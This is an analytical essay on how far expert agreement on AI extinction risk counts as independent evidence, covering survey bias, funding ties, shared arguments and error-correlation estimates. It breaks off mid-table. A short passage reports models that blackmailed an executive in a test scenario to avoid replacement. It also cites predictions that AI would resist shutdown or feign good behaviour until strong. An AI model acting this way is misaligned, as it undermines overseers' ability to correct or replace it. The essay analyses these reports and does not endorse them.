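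AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and an answer of 50% is hard to explain as a misstated tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who had not. If a little practice with small probabilities were enough to remove the fear, the first group's estimates should have been lower.

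This reply deals well with rounding, but some respondents may have had no figure in mind to round. A person who thinks "probably not, but who knows?" still has to give a percentage, and 5% is a natural choice. That answer is informative, because the person could have written zero. But the difference between 5% and 2%, or 5% and 10%, may then mean very little.

### The 85% who did not reply

Readers can conclude very little from a 15% response rate alone. In the 2023 survey, 47% of those who answered the first direct question put the risk at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 92%, depending on how the people who didn't reply would have answered. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 31%.

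AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias was small. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the organisers offered $50 to encourage people who did not care about the topic to take part. Only 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered something, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who did not finish were the least worried people in the sample, the median would still be 5%.

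Heavy participation by worried activists cannot explain the 5% median. The most persuasive evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called those effects a particular interest.

Some researchers do refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a way to explain why. Only 12 did so, and two of them disliked what they expected this research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts mentions an informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse for such reasons, though it considers that figure too high. If the figure were right, and all of those people put the risk below 10%, the 47% would fall to 43%.

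Other gaps in the sample have smaller or opposite effects. Women replied only two-thirds as often as the average researcher and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their low response rate lowers the overall figure.

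A larger survey is not necessarily more representative. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers that a team at University College London ran in summer 2024. AI Impacts reports that it had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, but that only 4% of those invited replied.

People have also asked whether AI Impacts shapes its results to please its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which would be an unlikely way to bias the sample. A better safeguard is that the team registered its plans for the 2023 survey in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so sceptics can repeat the analysis.

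### What happens without a sampling frame

The figures can look very different when respondents are self-selected. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the first direct question in the 2023 survey. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers.

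*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who come to hear about a danger are more likely to believe in it. It also lists other possible causes. Most of the audience came from outside the population that AI Impacts surveys, the Harvard question added a note about "unimpeded" development, people chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys. The study can't separate these effects. If self-selection explains even half of the 34-point difference between the means, its effect is larger than that of any wording change in the 2023 survey.

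It is hard to judge opinion among AI researchers from the signatures on an open letter. A survey that spreads through social media or a mailing list about AI safety has the same weakness, even if every respondent is an expert.

### Do the worried researchers know more?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they differ, and found that their answers fell into two camps. One camp sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The camps disagreed about how important AI safety is, although 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

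Many of the experts did not know the ideas behind the concern. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

One explanation is that researchers become worried when they learn the arguments. If so, some of the unworried researchers have not considered the arguments, and their low estimates should count for less than those of LeCun, who knows the arguments well and disagrees.

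People could equally be learning the vocabulary because they are already worried. Those who know astrology's terms are more likely to believe in it, mainly because believers are the ones who bother to learn them. A researcher who thinks AI takeover is silly has little reason to read about instrumental convergence, and may be right not to. A third factor, such as having colleagues who work on AI safety, could also produce both the knowledge and the worry.

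A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Field's survey fits all three, as do the slightly higher estimates that AI Impacts found among researchers who had thought more about the subject. A better test would be to explain the main arguments and the best replies to a random half of a group of researchers, then compare the two halves' estimates some months later. Even that would show only whether the arguments are persuasive, not whether they are sound.

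### What a median of 5% supports

The 2023 results included a median of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. This means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. Some wrote zero and others wrote 50%. People could survive permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability respondents gave. Scientific American recounts headlines announcing that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines were wrong to present 5% as a shared estimate and to treat it as the chance of extinction alone.

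Few of these researchers were predicting disaster. On the general question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But a town would close a bridge if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of collapsing, even if they all expected it to stand. The median is therefore good evidence that the risk deserves attention. It also shows that people in the field don't generally consider the idea absurd. 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does, up from 49% in 2016.

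The survey gives much less support to the claim that the risk is above 10%. On three of the four question wordings, most researchers gave a lower figure, and on the fourth they split almost evenly. The median doesn't justify counting all 2,778 respondents as concerned experts.

The support for any particular account of the danger is weaker still. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the problem that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. 54% of respondents thought this problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Of eleven scenarios, misinformation such as deepfakes worried the most respondents, and 86% called it a substantial or extreme concern. Taking action to gain power is central to a well-known argument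 that AI could cause human extinction, but of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, it was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

A survey answer can raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk, depending on where the reader starts, whereas a signature can only express concern. If researchers' estimates are even slightly informative about what the evidence supports, a reader who puts the risk at 0.1% should raise that figure after seeing a median of 5%, and a reader who puts it at 40% should lower it.

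## What do the concerned experts have in common?

If many of the concerned experts learned from the same teachers, worked for the same companies, took money from the same donors or accepted the same argument, they could all have made the same mistake. But a shared influence is a reason to discount their concern only if it would have made them worry even if AI were safe. Nearly all structural engineers learned the same mechanics, for example, and people don't trust them less because of it.

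### Teachers and students

Some of the experts who signed the extinction statement taught others who signed it. Hinton supervised Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton's former PhD students*), and Bengio supervised Ian Goodfellow (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Yoshua Bengio*). Two other signatories, Andrew Barto and David Silver, are linked through Richard Sutton, who was Barto's student and Silver's teacher. *Six degrees of separation*, a U of T News profile of Hinton, describes AI research as "a small, interconnected world" and puts Hinton at its centre.

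The same academic lineage includes people who disagree. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group and then supervised Wojciech Zaremba, who signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. Goodfellow studied at Stanford under Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic, before moving to Montreal to work with Bengio. It would be hard to predict whether a researcher feared extinction just from knowing who supervised them.

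Hinton also made his fears public in May 2023, eleven years after Sutskever's thesis. Sutskever could still have picked up Hinton's confidence in neural networks as a student, when much of the field doubted them. That confidence may have made both men quicker to expect very capable machines, but LeCun shared it and drew a different conclusion about the danger.

Direct supervision is also rare among well-known signatories. The 50 people whom the Center for AI Safety displays first form 1,225 possible pairs. Hinton supervised Sutskever, and Bengio supervised Goodfellow. Even 20 such supervisor-student pairs, each with an error correlation of 0.5, would add only about 0.008 to the group's average correlation.

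### The 50 names by employer

The Center for AI Safety gives each person's post beside their name. Sorted by main employer, the 50 divide as follows:

| Employer | People | Details |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 20 | Google and Google DeepMind 7, OpenAI 5, Anthropic 2, xAI 2, Microsoft 2, Inflection AI 1, Stability AI 1 |
| Universities and research academies | 22 | Four at Stanford, three at Berkeley, four at Chinese institutions |
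| Others | 8 | Governments, non-profits and other businesses |

Of the 29 people whom the center labels AI scientists, 12 worked for AI companies and 15 for universities or academies.

The center chose which 50 signatories to show first, presumably for their prominence, so these 50 are not a random sample. The heads of AI companies are among the most prominent people in the field, so the 40% figure for those who worked for AI companies can't be used to estimate the share in the full list, and a margin of error for it would be meaningless.

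Colleagues see the same unreleased models, but only 34 of the 1,225 pairs, about 3%, worked for the same AI company.

Past jobs connect more of them. At least 12 of the 50 had worked for Google or DeepMind, including Hinton, Sutskever and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later Inflection. At least nine had worked for OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who left to found Anthropic, and Igor Babuschkin, who had also worked at DeepMind before he co-founded xAI. Counting past employers raises the number of pairs with an AI company in common to at least 101, or 8% of all pairs.

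The overlap is greater in *Pacing the Frontier*. Eight of its first 20 listed signatories work for Anthropic, and at least six of those eight used to work for OpenAI. John Schulman signed the extinction statement as a co-founder of OpenAI and *Pacing the Frontier* as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song were professors at Berkeley when they signed the extinction statement, but by the time they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, they were vice-presidents at Google and Meta respectively.

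These careers weaken Tyler Johnston's argument that we should heed a warning when bitter rivals agree on it, since many of the rivals are former colleagues. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. They did not simply absorb their employer's opinions, though they may have kept its assumption that the danger from AI is real.

Companies also attract people who already hold a view, so staff at several companies can share a belief they did not get from their employers.

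### Who pays for the warnings and the forecasts?

The donor Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, appears repeatedly in the grant records. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI at the time and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

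That disclosure describes the best-documented case of close personal ties among the concerned experts. Dario Amodei and Christiano have each published widely quoted estimates of the risk, and a reader who treats those as two independent opinions is probably giving them too much weight.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Open Philanthropy says it began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its grants went to an organiser of statements, a leading academic centre and the main survey of researchers.

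Open Philanthropy began supporting the Center for AI Safety with $5.16 million in November 2022, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records $1.43 million in February 2023 for prizes and a fellowship for philosophers, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4.03 million in April, the month before the center published its statement. Open Philanthropy ended its support that October with $1.87 million, enough for about a year's operating costs.

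Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley opened in 2016 with $5.56 million from Open Philanthropy, and Dragan was among its first investigators. The center received another $11.96 million in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. AI Impacts received $345,000 towards its researcher survey in August 2023, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Open Philanthropy separately lists further funding for AI Impacts' general costs.

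The same donor also funded studies that report much lower estimates. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists $6.31 million for the institute in 2022, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists another $10.08 million in 2025.

| Recipient | Part in the debate | Grants listed above, or in the donor's records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employs concerned researchers | $30 million |
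| Russell's centre | Trains and employs researchers | $17.5 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Publishes superforecasters' lower estimates | $16.4 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Organised the extinction statement | $12.5 million |
| AI Impacts | Surveys AI researchers | At least $1.4 million |

Open Philanthropy funded the institute's work and awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which the superforecasters put the risk far below the experts' figure. The donor would probably not have done so if it had wanted only frightening numbers.

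A donor can still influence a debate by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy gave Russell the 2016 grant because it considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of. The money cannot explain his opinion, because he held it before he received the grant. The grant did help him train students and hire colleagues, which was one of its purposes. Open Philanthropy also paid $17,000 towards publicity for his book *Human Compatible*. A researcher with an equally well-founded belief that the risk was negligible would have had less reason to apply for funding.

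Recruitment can create a similar bias inside a study. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's staff and other members of the effective altruism movement, which promotes giving where it does the most good, referred the concerned experts who took part. Those experts were therefore not a representative sample of worried researchers.

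Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the people who paid for much of the work on AI risk, also invested in Anthropic, which builds the technology. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large investment round, of $124 million, and Anthropic named Moskovitz among the other investors. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Russell received about $340,000 from the institute in 2016, along with $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust and $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA.

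Funding priorities have since changed. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* announced that the organisation was winding down its forecasting fund. Manifund, a non-profit that helps donors make small grants, reports that Coefficient Giving has made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a single group. Readers may end up with more research by people who study how to prevent an AI disaster and less by people who estimate how likely one is.

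Grants cannot explain most of the concern in the surveys, because thousands of researchers answered and few of them can have depended on these donors. Grants matter more in the public debate, where the same few organisations gather signatures, commission studies and employ people who comment on those studies.

### Where the arguments came from

A shared argument can mislead people who have never met. Many warnings about extinction descend from a small set of canonical arguments, which writers developed over half a century:

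1. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.
2. In 1983 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that such machines would carry the world beyond human understanding. He called that moment a singularity.
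3. From the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that greater intelligence would not make a machine kind. Its makers would have to give it good goals, which he thought extremely hard.
4. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running, protect its goal from changes and acquire resources.
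5. In 2014 Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence*. He added that a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.
6. In *Human Compatible*, published in 2019, Russell restated the problem in terms familiar to AI researchers, as the danger of giving a system a fixed objective.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) traces the 2023 extinction statement to Vinge's essay, and Vinge's central idea to Good.

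The arguments for concern have more than one origin. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Russell draws on Wiener for his central problem, so that part of his case does not depend on Vinge or Yudkowsky.

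Good's argument also does not imply extinction by itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a group of experts who accept that AI could rapidly improve itself but expect its operators to stay in control. They fear that the first country or company to build such an AI will dominate everyone else. A warning about extinction also needs the claim that operators could lose control, which usually comes from Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Russell.

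Many worried researchers may not know that further claim in its original form, since most of the experts in Severin Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the idea in Omohundro's paper. Researchers who give extinction a 5% chance without knowing the term may have worked out something similar themselves, which would add evidence. They may instead have absorbed a version of it from colleagues, news reports or films, which would add very little.

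Klainerman disputes Good's step in the argument. He points out that today's systems can improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its underlying model. But he thinks none of them comes close to self-sustaining improvement. He compares this gap to that of chemists who can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living cell.

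If he is right, fears of a sudden intelligence explosion lose much of their support. *Pacing the Frontier* also loses some, because its signatories worry most about AI that automates AI research. His objection barely addresses fears of a slow loss of human influence or of attacks by the AI agents that already exist.

### Newer grounds for concern

Hinton's reason for concern draws little on Good or Vinge. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing their internal settings. People have to pass on knowledge in words, which is far slower, and much of what a person knows is lost when they die. Hinton concluded that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains, and might overtake people much sooner than he had thought.

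Hinton's argument supports the claim that machines will become smarter than people, but it doesn't establish what they would then do. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that machines overtake people and a 20% chance of disaster if they do, for an overall risk of 10%. If Hinton's argument raises the first figure to 90%, the overall risk rises to 18%. Further arguments that machines will be smarter cannot raise the risk above 20% unless the second figure rises too. Hinton says smarter machines would take control because they would seek power as a step towards other goals, which is close to Omohundro's argument.

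Other experts rely on what they have recently seen. *Pacing the Frontier* shows comments from 12 signatories before readers have to click for more, and at least six mention how fast AI is improving. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who has tested AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, wrote that progress keeps surprising her no matter how often she updates her predictions. Dawn Song based her comment about AI agents that exploit software flaws on her own tests.

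Song's work is the kind of separate inspection that Goldman says can add evidence, since the agents might have failed her tests. Chan's surprise is weaker evidence about extinction, because it shows that her earlier forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, and thousands of people saw the same models released.

Misbehaviour by AI agents bears more directly on control. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in an invented scenario, models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved a real company. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that AI systems would resist being switched off, long before anyone could test this on a capable system. An argument gains more support from a correct prediction that could have failed than from another reader who finds it convincing.

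These results are less independent of the canonical arguments than they look. Researchers often test for the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom described, and the models learned from text that includes decades of stories about machines turning on people. A model that blackmails an executive may be pursuing a goal, or it may be imitating those stories. The harm would be the same either way, but the distinction matters for predicting what future systems will do.

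Experts who read about the same new experiment also share evidence. If a thousand researchers become worried after reading about one blackmail test, their worry adds little evidence beyond the test itself, unless they know details that the public does not. Experiments by several teams, using different models and methods, would reduce the chance that one badly designed test has misled everyone.

### Signatories with less in common

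Four of the 50 displayed signatories worked at Chinese research institutions: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan at Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jianyi Zhang at an institute in Beijing. None of them worked for an American AI company at the time, so a wish to promote one can't easily explain why they signed. They could still have read the same papers as the other signatories.

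Later agreement between Chinese and Western scientists is less independent, because some of them, including Bengio and Russell, have met since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their 2024 Beijing statement, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, calls for coordination to avert a possible catastrophe. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the meetings, and Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* reports that Open Philanthropy gave about $1.17 million to the group that organises them. The four signatures from May 2023 predate the first meeting, so they are better evidence of separate judgement than a text the scientists drafted together.

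People from other disciplines probably make different mistakes from AI researchers. Joseph Sifakis won a Turing Award for methods of checking that computer systems do what their designers intended, which is close to the problem of controlling AI. Alan Robock studies climate and the effects of nuclear war, and Angela Kane was the United Nations' head of disarmament. They can judge the nuclear side of the extinction statement's comparison between AI and nuclear war. For their views on AI, they may have relied on the AI scientists who also signed.

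Experts who became concerned late have shown that they do not accept the argument automatically, since they had years to become alarmed and did not. Hinton had long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he changed his mind shortly before leaving Google. Bengio has described a similar change after ChatGPT came out. But the two men have known each other for decades, and they changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same generation of language models. Their conversions are evidence that the models impressed two excellent judges, who may both have misjudged them in the same way.

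According to the encyclopedia article *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton resigned from Google so that he could "freely speak out" about the risks of AI. He gave up a senior job, but he was 75 and had been there for ten years, so he sacrificed less than a younger researcher would have.

Some staff have challenged their employers without leaving. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed the company's head of global affairs about its relationship with Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI regulation. Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain later criticised the fund publicly under their own names. Their criticism makes it harder to dismiss their statements about AI risk as company marketing, though neither man's complaint was about extinction.

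Concern about AI risk can also benefit an expert's career. Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI, and Russell has a book and a research centre on the subject. Staff on a company's safety team would have less to do if everyone agreed that AI was safe. Most of these people were worried before they had these posts, but they would now have a lot to lose by concluding that they had been wrong.

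### The same tests for the sceptics

LeCun had a strong financial reason to play down the risk when he worked for Meta, which would have had to comply with any new rules. He left in 2025 and apparently did not change his mind. He then started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which takes a different approach from today's language models, so he now has a commercial reason to argue that those models won't lead much further. As with Hinton, he held his opinion before he had his current interest in promoting it.

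Ng has led AI research at Google and Baidu and has founded several businesses that depend on AI. If half of the industry's sceptics would dismiss the risk whatever the evidence, their dismissals are weaker evidence, as are warnings that people issue for commercial reasons. The industry has far more money to spend on reassuring people than Open Philanthropy has spent on funding concern about the risk, and some of the industry's money goes to Leading the Future.

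Sceptics also have teachers and colleagues in common. Sayash Kapoor did his doctorate under Arvind Narayanan at Princeton, and the two write together, so they don't count as two separate critics of the pause letter. Klainerman also teaches at Princeton, but so does Jaime Fernández Fisac, who signed the extinction statement, so a shared university is poor evidence of a shared opinion on either side.

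Klainerman has a professional interest in the future of mathematics, but no AI company to protect. He objects that confident predictions of superhuman AI demoralise young mathematicians, and he calls such predictions as irresponsible as predictions that AI will soon kill everyone. This interest might make him slower to accept evidence that AI can replace mathematicians, but it would not obviously bias his views on extinction.

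Klainerman and LeCun are sceptical for different reasons. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people and thinks engineers can design them to stay under control. Klainerman doubts that machines will match human judgement and imagination, partly because he thinks the mind has access to a reality beyond the physical world. A single flaw is therefore unlikely to undermine both men's opinions. But a reader persuaded by one man has to reject much of what the other believes about AI.

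Sceptical arguments also have common origins. Klainerman argues that human thought depends on living in a body, with hunger, pain and fear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar case against AI in 1972, and many later critics have repeated it. Sceptics who argue that AI lacks something human could all be wrong for the same reason, just as people who rely on Bostrom could. Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will keep supplying the new ideas behind major improvements in AI. If AI systems begin to supply those ideas, every sceptic whose argument depends on this expectation will be wrong at the same time.

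## How many independent sources does the agreement amount to?

Nobody can measure the error correlation ρ for the experts who worry about AI. Measuring it takes many questions with known answers, such as the 1,000 sentence pairs that Kohli gave to nine language models, and no question about human extinction has a known answer. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that will settle only one question, and nobody will be left to score the forecasts if AI kills everyone.

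The median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics decades later than it did. When most of a field errs in the same direction, its members probably share some mistaken assumptions about how fast AI improves. This error doesn't show whether they also share mistakes about how dangerous AI is.

So anyone estimating ρ has to judge it from what the experts have in common. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the reasons judges' opinions coincide, and finds that how closely they coincide depends heavily on whether the clues they use tend to point the same way. Two experts can therefore rely on different clues and still be wrong together. For example, one may worry because AI is improving fast and another because AI agents misbehave in tests, but both are watching the same few companies' models.

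### Seven clusters of fifty

The following estimate is an illustration, because its inputs are guesses about overlap. Suppose 350 AI scientists sign a statement, roughly as many as signed the extinction statement. More than 300 AI scientists signed that one, according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

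Divide the 350 into seven clusters of 50. One cluster might be the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, another the staff of Google, and others the researchers around Hinton and Bengio, those at Berkeley and Stanford, those at AI safety non-profits, those in China, and computer scientists from other specialities. Real clusters would overlap and vary in size. Let the error correlation be 0.5 within a cluster. The formula for judges who come in groups then gives

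effective number = 350 / (1 + 49 × 0.5 + 300 × ρb) = 350 / (25.5 + 300ρb)

where ρb is the correlation between people in different clusters. If ρb is 0.2, the signatories are worth about four independent judges. If it is 0.05 they are worth about nine, and if it is 0 about 14. More signatures from the same clusters hardly change these numbers:

| Signatories | ρb = 0.2 | ρb = 0.05 | ρb = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
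| 7 (one from each cluster) | 3.2 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 350 (seven clusters of 50) | 4.1 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| 3,500 (seven clusters of 500) | 4.1 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| 700 (fourteen clusters of 50) | 4.5 | 12.1 | 27.5 |

When the correlation between clusters (ρb) is 0.2, seven well-chosen people provide most of the information that 3,500 would. Even doubling the number of clusters adds little, because the new clusters share the old ones' errors. New clusters help a lot only when they have almost nothing in common with the existing ones.

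Extra signatures can even make a simple count less informative. Suppose another 1,400 employees of AI companies sign, 700 in each of two clusters. If everyone's opinion counts equally, those two clusters dominate, and at a ρb of 0.2 all 1,750 people are equivalent to only 3.2 independent judges, down from 4.1. Giving each cluster the same weight, whatever its size, keeps the figure at 4.1.

When the clusters have much in common, the effective number of independent sources depends more on the correlation between clusters (ρb) than on the correlation within them. At a ρb of 0.2, halving the correlation within clusters raises the effective number from 4.1 to 4.8, while halving ρb raises it to 6.3. At a ρb of 0.05, the correlation within clusters matters more. Halving it gives an effective number of 12.4, while halving ρb gives 10.6.

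Statisticians have known for decades that such results depend heavily on the assumed correlation between sources. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reported that a combined judgement is "quite sensitive" to it. Clemen and Winkler called the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low".

### Panels with known answers

No one seems to have published an effective number of independent sources for experts on AI risk. Wilson (2017) notes in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* that most mathematical methods for combining experts' judgements assume the experts are independent. But researchers have measured the correlation between experts on other panels.

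The best human data come from *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which examined 40 panels of at least ten specialists each. The 698 experts estimated 586 quantities from their own fields whose true values were known. Each expert gave a best guess and a range, and Cooke calculated where the true value fell in that expert's range of uncertainty. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between two experts on the same panel. The average panel had about 17 members, which by the formula is equivalent to 2.4 independent experts. Adding more members could not raise that number above 2.6.

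Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured dependence more crudely, by whether each expert's best guess was above or below the truth. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a dispersion study for European and American nuclear authorities, and 0.32 among five property investment managers. They also tested 26 panels for independence and could reject it in only about half, remarking that many people would have expected more dependence.

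In their own data, ten of the 11 panels that had answered at least 19 questions with known answers failed the test of independence, compared with only two of the 15 panels that had answered 15 or fewer. The panels with fewer questions probably had records too short to reveal a correlation that was there.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found similar figures for language models. It used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check product labels for online shops. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Adding a new prompt for a model already in use helped much less than adding a new model family. Similarly, an extra signatory from a cluster already represented adds less than one from a new cluster.

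In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, built from five small models with two prompts each. More accurate judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

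| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (Cooke) | About 17 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Dispersion experts (Kallen and Cooke) | 8 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| Property managers (Kallen and Cooke) | 5 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Language models (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Language models (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Language models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

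The effective numbers for the human panels come from putting the measured correlations into the formula. They fit the rule of thumb in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge that ten similar experts may give as much information as two or three independent sources.

If AI scientists in different clusters were as strongly correlated as Cooke's specialists, the 350 signatories would count as about 2.5 independent judges. Kohli's rough estimate that ten human annotators count as four to six independent ones implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16, which would make the signatories equivalent to five to seven. An effective number of about four therefore looks reasonable, and anything from two to nine is possible. Fourteen is hard to believe because it requires mistakes in different clusters to be independent, although nearly all of these people have watched the same models improve and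 many have read the same arguments.

Adding people with different expertise can help, but it may increase a group's independence more than its accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of independent sources doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 because the two kinds of model seldom made the same mistakes. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six leading models, but the three leading models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. Nuclear experts and climate scientists may likewise make a list of signatories more independent without making it more accurate about AI.

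Cooke also found that agreement was no guide to how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges included or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be among the more accurate members of panels that were accurate overall, but among the less accurate members of inaccurate panels.

### From four sources to a level of confidence

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI risk a 10% chance, and each independent source has a likelihood ratio of 2. Four sources multiply the odds of 1:9 by 16, which raises the probability to 64%. Nine sources raise it to 98%. If the ratio is only 1.3, four sources raise it to 24% and nine to 54%.

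With four sources, raising the ratio from 1.3 to 2 adds 40 percentage points. That is more than going from four sources to nine adds at a ratio of 1.3. These figures also ignore the unknown number of people who declined to sign.

The effective number of independent sources may also be the wrong measure. If the experts all relied on a single argument that would convince everyone 90% of the time when a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, their agreement would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 10% to at most 25%, however many of them signed.

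A reader who isn't sure which description is right should be less confident than the midpoint between 25% and 64%, because agreement is itself a sign that one argument lies behind it. Suppose that each of four independent sources would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. All four would endorse a true claim only 13% of the time, whereas the single argument would produce agreement on it 90% of the time. A reader who initially considered the two descriptions equally likely should end up only 27% confident in the claim.

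To get well above 25%, the reader needs evidence that the experts reached their views independently. Song's tests of AI agents and the 2023 signatures from China are better evidence of this than another thousand signatures from the leading companies would be.

### The same signatures and three different claims

A signature on the extinction statement is better evidence that AI risk deserves attention than that the risk is above 10%. The likelihood ratio of 2 for the first claim assumes that 60% of experts would sign if the risk deserved attention and 30% if it didn't. If 60% would sign when the evidence supported a risk above 10%, and 46% when it supported only 3%, the ratio for the second claim is 1.3. This ratio is lower because many of the same people would find a 3% chance of extinction alarming enough to sign.

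The statement describes no particular route to disaster, so it hardly supports Bostrom's account over Kulveit and Douglas's. A ratio of 1.05 may be generous. A reader who starts at 10% on each claim would end up here:

| Claim | Ratio per source | One source | Four sources | Nine sources | Fourteen sources |
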